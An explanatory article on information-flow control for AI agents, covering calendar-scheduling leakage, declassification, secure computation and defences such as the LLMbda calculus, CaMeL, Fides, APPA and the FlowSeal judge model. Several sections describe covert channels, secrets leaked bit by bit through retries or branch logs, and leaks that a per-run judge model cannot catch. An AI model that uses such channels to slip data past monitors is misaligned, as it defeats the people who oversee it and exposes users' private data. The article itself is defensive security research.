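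The developers checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof covers the core program that handles users' requests, but not the web software around it. A scheduler could have a similar guarantee in which an accepted invitation replaces the opening of discussion.

### Recovering a calendar from permitted answers

Delimited release applies to one run of a program. If B can keep rerunning the scheduler with different calendars, each run can satisfy delimited release while the answers together reveal everything about when A is free.

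If the scheduler returns all common free slots, B can learn all of A's free slots in one run by claiming to be free all the time. If the scheduler returns only the earliest common slot, B can first claim to be free all the time, then only after the slot it was given, and so on. This takes one run for each of A's free slots and one more to find out that there are no others. If the scheduler reports only whether a common slot exists, B can claim to be free in one slot at a time and learn the whole calendar in 16 runs.

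The choice of questions affects how quickly an agent can learn a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands note that repeatedly testing whether a secret equals a guess can eventually reveal the whole secret. Testing guesses of A's entire calendar could take 65,535 tries, since there are 2¹⁶ possible calendars, whereas testing one slot at a time takes 16. Sabelfeld and Myers give a similar example, an electronic wallet that reveals whether it holds enough money for a purchase. A program can read the balance one bit at a time by halving the price with each question and subtracting the price from the balance whenever the answer is yes. Delimited release rejects a single program that does this in a loop, but it does not stop a customer who asks about a new price in each run.

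Robust declassification addresses B's power to choose. It requires that an attacker who can change part of the system learn no more than one who only watches. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, developed ways to check this property for programs. Notes from the University of Oregon state it as a comparison of four runs:

if s[a] ≈ s′[a], then s[a′] ≈ s′[a′]

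Here s and s′ are two versions of the system with different secrets, a and a′ are two pieces of code the attacker might supply, and ≈ means "looks the same to the attacker".

Suppose A's calendar in s differs from the one in s′ only on Tuesday. B's code gets the same answer in both states if it queries Monday, but different answers if it queries Tuesday, so a scheduler that lets B choose the day is not robust. Fixing the day in advance is not enough if B can still lie about being free, because a false "free" reveals whether A is free that day and a false "busy" hides it. Strictly applied, robustness rules out any scheduler that relies on B to report B's own calendar.

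Qualified robustness relaxes this by letting a designer endorse certain inputs, that is, treat them as trustworthy enough to influence a release. The designer might endorse B's calendar only if B's employer has signed it. The property doesn't protect against false values in endorsed inputs, so its strength depends on how good the designer's reasons are for trusting those inputs.

In the calendar problem, each agent is a possible attacker from the other's point of view. Chong and Myers's *Decentralized Robustness* extended the definition to parties that distrust each other. *Decentralized Delimited Release* similarly lets each party set its own release policy. It uses a monitor to block programs that launder one release through another, though the monitor also blocks some secure runs.

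A simpler defence is to limit the number of questions. Five yes-or-no answers can't reveal more than five bits of A's calendar, whatever B asks. An answer that names the earliest common slot has 17 possible values, including "none", so it can carry up to about 4.1 bits. Programmers can build such limits into the release itself. The Haskell library *SecLib.Declassification*, available on Hackage, has a function called *ntimes* for releases that a program may use only a set number of times. For AI agents, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) goes further by requiring a person to approve the exact content and recipient for some sensitive data. Each approval expires after one use.

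Limits on the number of questions work less well if B can ask under several names or get colleagues to ask, and they get in the way of people who meet often. A separate limit for each pair of people can't prevent colleagues from combining the answers they get, while a shared limit would let one busy colleague use up the whole office's allowance.

### Computing the answer without showing the calendars

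Even if B asks one honest question, somebody has to compute the answer. A trusted scheduler could do it, but A and B may not trust anyone with both calendars. Secure multiparty computation makes the scheduler unnecessary by letting parties compute a function of their private inputs without revealing anything beyond the output. Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their wealth. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a method that works for any number of parties and any function they can feasibly compute.

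Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, describe the usual two-party technique, garbled circuits, for two companies that want to count the age groups they both target. Each company writes its list as a row of zeros and ones, so the problem has the same form as comparing calendars. For A and B it works as follows:

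1. They write the computation as a circuit. Each slot has an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both agents are free, and further gates pick out the earliest such slot.
2. A chooses two random keys for every wire in the circuit, one standing for 0 and one for 1. A then encrypts each gate's table of results so that one key for each input unlocks exactly one output key.
3. A sends B the encrypted circuit and the keys that represent A's calendar. The keys look random, so B can't tell which ones mean "free".
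4. B obtains the keys for its own calendar by oblivious transfer, a procedure in which A offers two keys and B receives one of them without A finding out which.
5. B works through the circuit gate by gate. A gives B the means to decode the final output but none of the intermediate ones, and B tells A the answer.

This basic version protects the agents as long as both follow the steps, even if they study everything they receive. Stopping an agent that cheats, for instance by encrypting a different circuit, requires extra checks. No version can stop B from lying about when it is free or from asking again next week.

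The privacy also relies on cryptographic assumptions. A's messages depend on A's calendar, and someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The method therefore provides something like delimited release, but only against observers who can't break the encryption.

### What two agents must reveal without cryptography

If two agents can't rely on the limits of each other's computing power, they have to reveal more than the answer. Suppose they must always determine correctly whether both are free in a single slot. One of them has to send the first message that depends on its own calendar. If A sends it, B learns something about A's calendar even when B is busy, a case in which the answer alone would have revealed nothing about A.

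With three or more agents, this obstacle can disappear. *From Information to Exact Communication* (Braverman, Garg and colleagues, 2012) mentions protocols that let such a group compute a function while learning only its value. These protocols need private links and a limit on how many agents collude, but no unproven assumption about computing power.

For two agents, Braverman and colleagues calculated exactly how little they can reveal. They measure a protocol by its information cost,

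I(Π;X|Y) + I(Π;Y|X)

where Π is the full exchange of messages, including any random values the agents share. The first term is what B learns about A's calendar, and the second is what A learns about B's.

Suppose there is one slot, and a separate fair coin flip decides whether each agent is free. The answer alone reveals half a bit to each agent, or 1 bit in total. If both agents state whether they are free, they reveal 2 bits. If A speaks first and B replies only when A is free, they reveal 1.5 bits. Braverman and colleagues' best protocol reveals about 1.36 bits. In it, a clock runs from 0 to 1. A busy agent picks a random moment and signals when the clock reaches it, while a free agent stays silent. The first signal ends the protocol with the answer no. If nobody has signaled by the end, both are free.

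The protocol reveals less because it stops at the first buzz, which leaves the other agent's status uncertain. If A buzzes halfway through, B learns that A is busy, but A doesn't know whether B is free or is busy and picked a later moment. A now puts the chance that B is free at two thirds instead of one half. Averaged over all the moments A might pick, a busy A learns roughly 0.36 bits about B, compared with nothing from the answer alone.

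No ordinary protocol can quite achieve this, because the clock moves continuously and real agents exchange a finite number of messages. With r rounds of messages, the extra information revealed is proportional to 1/r². If the agents are not equally likely to be free, one of them first sends a message that evens out the probabilities.

Braverman and colleagues' two main figures cover the worst case and long calendars:

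- Finding all common free slots: about 1.4923 bits per slot. This is the total that the agents learn about each other's calendars under the best protocol that never makes a mistake, when the probabilities are the worst possible. In that case both agents are free 39% of the time, both are busy 8% of the time, and each is free alone 26% of the time. The answers themselves account for about 1.27 of the 1.49 bits. The same figure is the number of bits the agents must exchange per slot, as the number of slots grows and the permitted chance of error approaches zero.
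- Learning only whether a common free slot exists: about 0.4827 bits per slot. This is also the number of bits the agents must exchange per slot, under the same two limits. It equals the worst-case information cost for a slot when the agents are never both free, but the protocol would still have to notice if they were.

For 1,000 slots, the agents would exchange roughly 1,492 bits to find all common slots, compared with 2,000 if they swapped calendars. Learning only whether a common slot exists would take roughly 483 bits. That answer is a single bit, so most of what the agents exchange isn't part of it. Cryptography can hide the rest from them, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits they exchange.

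The agents can exchange fewer bits if they have few free slots. If each has at most k free slots in a much longer calendar, they can find out whether any coincide by exchanging about 2.885k bits, however long the calendar is. Tolerating mistakes also reduces the exchange slightly. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Trading information complexity for error*, showed that allowing a small error probability ε lowers the 0.4827 by an amount proportional to the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

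Most people use a much simpler method and suggest times in order until one suits. Suppose the calendars are long and each agent is free half the time. If A proposes its free slots in order, the agents go through four slots on average to find a match. B learns whether A was free in each of those slots, or 4 bits, because A skips a slot only when it is busy. A learns whether B was free only in the slots A proposed, or 2 bits. Learning just the earliest common slot would have given each agent 2 bits about the other's calendar, so only A reveals more than necessary.

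### Trusted models as go-betweens

Circuits work well for calendars made of zeros and ones, but they are much harder to use if A's calendar has a note like "could move the dentist, but not if it's raining" and B would rather not meet straight after a flight. Shumailov and colleagues propose using a machine learning model as the trusted third party for such problems. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. The model must keep no memory of the task, and the parties need a way to verify that the system running is the one they agreed on.

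The output limit is the part most like delimited release. If the system can return only one of 16 slots or "none", a single answer can carry at most about 4.1 bits, even if the model makes a mistake or is manipulated. The limit doesn't control how the model chooses a slot, so a corrupted model could still use that choice to signal a fact about A's health. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, partly because a request in ordinary language may not define an exact function to compute.

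When asked to check solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, a standard example in cryptography, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time, though it more often wrote correct code for the check. Models have improved a lot since then, but there is still little reason to use one where a short program will do. A model could turn each person's notes into a list of free slots, and a garbled circuit could then compare the lists.

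Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory the operator can't read. The hardware signs a record of the model, inputs and outputs, so the parties can check what ran. The response time could reveal the length of the answer, which could in turn reveal, for example, how many items two lists share. Duddu and He therefore pad short answers so that the model always generates the same number of tokens.

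The protected area doesn't stop the model from repeating secrets in its answer. Duddu and He trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to resist requests for secrets, and added a second model that checks answers and rewrites those that reveal too much. They report negligible leakage and a performance drop of less than six percentage points on unrelated tasks. But they count a leak only when an answer discloses an item on a list of sensitive details, such as names. Delimited release would also forbid an answer that revealed anything about the input beyond the agreed result. The tests also exclude side-channel attacks on the hardware.

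### What scheduling agents reveal in practice

Most AI scheduling assistants have no such protection. *ScheduleMe* (2025), for example, reports that its assistant sends event titles, notes, locations and participants' names to cloud-hosted models without any dedicated privacy mechanism. The agents in *MASBench* (2026) see only their own calendars, but they negotiate in a conversation that every participant can read.

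The reason someone is busy is often more sensitive than the time. *PiSAs* (2026) tests whether agents can share the time without the reason. In one scenario, someone avoids a certain meeting room after an argument with a manager. The organiser needs to know only that this person's meetings should be in another room.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents reveal about the times themselves. In each of 90 tasks, five agents with private 16-slot calendars had to arrange five meetings, each for three of them, and could move existing appointments for a penalty. After each meeting, the researchers asked every agent what it believed about the others' calendars and measured how far those beliefs had moved from an even chance towards the truth. This probably underestimates the leakage, because a separate model that read the messages found more.

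When moving any appointment carried the same penalty, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest leakage score, 19.2, and scheduled 90% of its meetings. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, 5.3, and scheduled 77%. But revealing more did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a leakage score of 13.7 and scheduled 85% of its meetings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.9 and scheduled 86%.

Zou and colleagues also found that when agents kept quiet, the others could lack information they needed to share the inconvenience fairly. If B doesn't know that moving A's appointment would be very inconvenient, B may ask A to move it when B could easily have moved its own. The agents could instead enter how inconvenient each move would be into a secure computation that returns only the least inconvenient slot for the group. That slot would still reveal something about what they entered, and an agent could exaggerate its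 own inconvenience to avoid having to move an appointment.

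## Teams of language-model agents under flow control

An engineer can often prove that one output of an ordinary program does not depend on a given input. Nobody can reliably do this for a language model, because any part of its context (the text it works from) may affect any word it writes. If a model reads a salary list and then tells somebody the office's opening hours, it has probably not mixed the two, but its wording could still depend on the salaries.

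Flow control systems attach labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the cautious rule, which gives a model's output the combined labels of everything in its context. If the labels are "public" and "secret", one secret input makes the output secret. If the labels list permitted readers, only people allowed to read every input may read the output. Labels can also record trust, in which case one untrusted input makes the output untrusted.

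### Label creep

Suppose three agents look after an office's website. A looks things up, B edits, and C publishes. C may publish only public text.

1. A looks up the staff's salaries for an unrelated job. A's context now contains a secret, so A's label changes from public to secret.
2. B asks A for the opening hours, and A replies "9 to 5". The reply comes from a secret context, so it is secret, and so is B once B has read it.
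3. B sends C a corrected notice about the opening hours, which makes C secret too.
4. C tries to publish the notice, and the system refuses.

The notice contains nothing about salaries, but C can no longer publish it or anything else. This spread of restrictive labels is called label creep. C could have published the notice if A had sent the opening hours before looking up the salaries.

Dropping labels when one agent writes to another wouldn't solve the problem, because A could then pass the salaries to C through B. Zhang's Agent libOS keeps the labels on messages between agents for this reason.

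Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep in one test this way, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. *GIF* (2026) estimates the flow between individual tokens and has a language model decide whether to allow the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. All three replace a guarantee with an estimate, which is risky when a small leak can do serious harm.

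### Arranging the team

Gregory and colleagues asked how much label creep a designer can prevent just by arranging the agents well. They ran simulations without language models. Each task consisted of 20 tool calls (requests to programs such as databases), some of which needed the results of others. The simulation divided the calls at random among five agents and marked some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call or handled a labelled message stayed labelled, because the simulation had no declassification.

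They compared ten topologies, or patterns of links between agents:

- a mesh, in which every agent can talk to every other
- a star, in which a hub relays the messages
- a hierarchy, in which managers relay them
- a ring
- five random networks
- an ideal network for each task, with a direct link wherever one agent needs another's result and no other links

The measure of utility loss is the share of tool calls that are sensitive or run while the agent is already labelled. With four sensitive calls, the loss exceeded the ideal network's by about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal network, because a message between two agents never has to pass through a third. In a star, the hub becomes labelled when it relays something sensitive, and can then spread the label to agents that never needed the sensitive result.

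Across the nine topologies other than the ideal one, networks with a higher density, the share of possible links that exist, almost always lost less utility (rank correlation −0.96). The correlation does not show how much extra links reduce the loss, and the gaps of 3 to 5 points suggest that the reduction is modest when few calls are sensitive.

Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, since each agent has a separate context. But it raises the number of links to monitor in a mesh from 10 to 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a random network could come close to the mesh's performance with 70% fewer links on average, but the five-agent network they sampled at that setting had only 30% fewer.

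Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents lowered the loss in every topology. The loss fell most in the ideal network, which widened the gap between it and the other networks.

Even the ideal network can't eliminate the loss, partly because sensitive calls count towards it. If 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50%. Calls that use a sensitive result also count, as do later, unrelated calls by the same agent.

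These figures measure exposure to labels, not how much work fails. A labelled call may still be allowed, for instance if it writes to a secret file, and a single blocked call can make a whole task fail. The number of links is only a rough guide to monitoring overhead, which also depends on traffic.

The simulation leaves out one information flow that noninterference would count. When the next call belongs to another agent but needs no data from the last call, control passes to that agent without a label. But an agent that starts because another has finished has learned something about the other's progress.

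### The LLMbda calculus

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove that labels track every flow in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. A good topology doesn't guarantee this. Programs in the calculus can send messages to a model, run code that the model writes, and clear a conversation or copy it for a side task. Every value has a label, and each conversation has the combined label of the messages in it. The model's reply gets at least the conversation's label, and so do the results of any code in the reply.

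The labels also have to account for messages an agent doesn't send. Suppose A writes to B only if a certain salary is above a threshold. If B's conversation became secret only when a message arrived, it would stay public when none did, and B could learn from the silence that the salary was not above the threshold. The calculus therefore stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation based on a secret test.

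Stopping the program reveals something too, since it happens only when the salary is high. The theorem allows this exception, and is called termination-insensitive for that reason. Take two runs that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ and ν give the probability of each result as the observer sees it. If a program might stop early or run forever, its probabilities add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists such that

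μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result, and the values of ω add up to at most 1

If both programs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω. The observer then sees the same probabilities in both cases, which is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. If either program might not finish, half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and ν is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. For example, if one program always finishes and the other fails to one time in ten, this distance is at most 0.05.

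The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the program is running, and it doesn't require the model to behave well. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and it applies to the same interpreter that calls the model. The main gap is that the theory treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas real agents use outside databases and services.

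Strict noninterference also makes some jobs impossible. If only trusted data may affect payments, an agent can't pay a bill described in an untrusted file. The calculus therefore has an *endorse* construct that relabels chosen data as trusted. Each label has separate parts for trust and secrecy, and a second theorem shows that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets. Endorsement does remove the guarantee that untrusted data can't affect trusted actions.

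The endorsement construct does not limit an untrusted source's influence, but a program can do so by accepting only one of a few fixed categories from that source. Swapping the secrecy and trust parts of the label would turn endorsement into declassification, which gives up some secrecy but keeps the guarantee about trust.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in the calculus, on 16 simulated banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of its runs with endorsement and 62.5% without it. Using MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 65% and 54%. The margins of error are over 20 points, so these differences could be due to chance. But three of the tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file, which it can't do without endorsement.

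A failed attempt normally leaves labelled error messages in the agent's context, which restrict the next attempt. Randori avoids this by practising in a simulated bank, where it can treat all data as trusted, before it runs its program on the real bank.

### Fixed plans and hidden values

In CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, a planning model writes a program for the whole task in advance, without seeing any data. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the data and supplies values for the program's variables. This keeps the data out of the planning model's context, but it also means that discoveries made during the task can't change the plan.

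CaMeL comes closest to noninterference from the data to the plan, but its designers haven't proved that it achieves noninterference. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in how it handles secrets. The first resembles the unsent message. CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program changes the variable, but not when a test on secret data makes the program skip the change, so the unchanged variable can reveal the secret while still labelled public. The second comes from a loop outside CaMeL's checks that restarts failed programs. Each failure can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal all of it. CaMeL's users therefore have to trust the program that tracks the labels, as well as the planning model and the labels on the original data.

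Fides, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. If a tool returns data that would raise the planner's label, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still send a colleague a summary of some emails without reading the emails or the summary. It has an isolated model summarise the variable that holds the emails and store the result in a second variable, which the planner then sends.

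The planner can't leave the variable holding the emails unopened and do nothing else if its next step depends on what they contain. It can ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question about them, and the policy can allow the planner to act on the answer because the answer carries at most one bit. Alternatively, the planner can open the variable and accept the stricter label.

Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of steps on the stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

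if d₁ and d₂ look the same to a public observer, g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too

Explicit secrecy compares what the same steps do to different data, but it does not cover the choice of steps, which may depend on a secret. For example, if the planner uses a secret to decide whether to send a public notice to Ann or to Bob, explicit secrecy still holds, although Ann learns something about the secret when the notice arrives. Besides trusting the tools and their labels, users therefore have to trust the planner not to reveal secrets through such choices. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input.

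Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool from writing public data after another tool had read a secret. The argument about observed help applies here too, since any public action the planner could still choose would be a channel.

Fides doesn't show its planner the policy, so the planner can raise its own label unnecessarily. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives the planner the labels and rules. This version completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without human help. It can also ask a person to endorse data instead of approving each action. If an untrusted to-do list has ten items that each need approval, the person can endorse the list once instead of approving ten actions.

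### Branches and approved releases

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, proved that once an agent's label blocks it from releasing something, no amount of further reading can remove the block, because reading can only tighten the label. Their system, APPA, therefore tells a blocked agent about other ways to continue. Depending on the reason for the block, the agent may be able to:

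- complete an earlier step that the policy requires
- get approval for that exact tool call from a person, a fixed rule or a second model
- put the data through an approved transformation, such as removing names
- do the sensitive reading in a separate branch

A branch is a temporary copy of the agent. It starts with the parent's context and label, reads the sensitive data, and can return an answer in a format the parent set beforehand, such as one item from a list. The rest of the branch's work does not enter the parent's context. On the office website, A could have looked up the salaries in a branch and kept its own context public, as long as the policy treated the branch's answer as public.

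Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a restricted format is still a channel. The record of completed actions shared by the parent and its branches is another channel. A branch that has read a secret can perform or skip a permitted action, and the parent can find out which it did by attempting a call that APPA allows only if nobody has performed that action. This works like Lampson's file lock, and APPA's guarantees don't cover such covert channels.

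APPA guarantees that whenever a call goes ahead despite failing a rule about who may receive data or how trusted the data must be, the log contains an approval for that exact call. This guarantee is closest to intransitive noninterference, with the approvers and approved transformations as the trusted intermediaries. Kravchenko and colleagues say that it is not general noninterference. Users must trust the intermediaries and the descriptions of what each tool reads and does.

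The ways to continue greatly increased the completion rate. On simulated office workflows, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs with APPA, compared with 35% without the suggested remedies and 56.5% without branches.

### A second model as judge

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) present FlowSeal, which is for personal assistants that can read their owner's private records. If an assistant has read protected records and then tries to write to someone outside the owner's list of trusted contacts, a second model checks the message. This model receives only the records and the proposed message, and labels the message "safe" or "blocked".

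Shim and colleagues tested this on requests that the assistant could fulfil without revealing anything private. The assistant completed 72.4% of them with the judge, 79.4% when the check always returned "safe", and none when it always returned "blocked", so the labels alone would have stopped them all.

FlowSeal did worse when the assistant was supposed to share private records and the owner would consent if asked. The assistant shared 32.7% of these records under FlowSeal, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often.

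Its theorem states that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised outsider unless the judge makes a mistake. This guarantee is closest to the military rule against writing secret data to a lower level, with an exception for whatever the judge approves. Users have to trust the judge's understanding of language, the code that intercepts messages, and the labels on the records.

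The table gives completion rates from these tests, with ranges covering several models.

| System | Test | Completed with restrictions | Completed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 16 banking tasks | 37.5% | 67–71% |
| Randori, with endorsement | 16 banking tasks | 65–75% | Not tested |
| Fides, two configurations | 20 office workflows | 36–46% | 90–92.5% |
| APPA | 20 office workflows | 87–91% | 90–92.5% |
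| FlowSeal | 105 requests to an assistant | 72.4% | 79.4% |

Systems can be compared directly only if they took the same test, and even then with care. Kravchenko and colleagues configured Fides themselves, and the policies they used had no rules for some things the workflows required, such as performing an action exactly once. The low Fides figures are therefore poor evidence about label creep.

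A model that judges one run at a time cannot detect leaks that appear only when runs are compared, however capable it is. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its owner is free but not why the owner is busy at other times. Suppose the owner is busy on Monday but free on Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is a confidential interview, and Wednesday if it is an ordinary meeting. Either offer is harmless by itself, but the choice between them depends on what Monday's appointment is.

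The policy is a form of delimited release, so, as with noninterference, only a pair of runs can violate it. A judge that never blocks a compliant run therefore can't block either offer, however capable it is. Pandey and colleagues showed a pair of runs like this to nine language models. The models approved nearly every action when they saw the runs separately, but flagged the problem when they saw them together. If the assistant behaves randomly, even comparing runs gives only statistical evidence of a leak.

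An older technique that Pandey and colleagues mention avoids the need for such a judge by running a separate copy of the program for each security level. The public copy of an agent receives only public data, so it can publish anything, but it can't use information from the secret copy.
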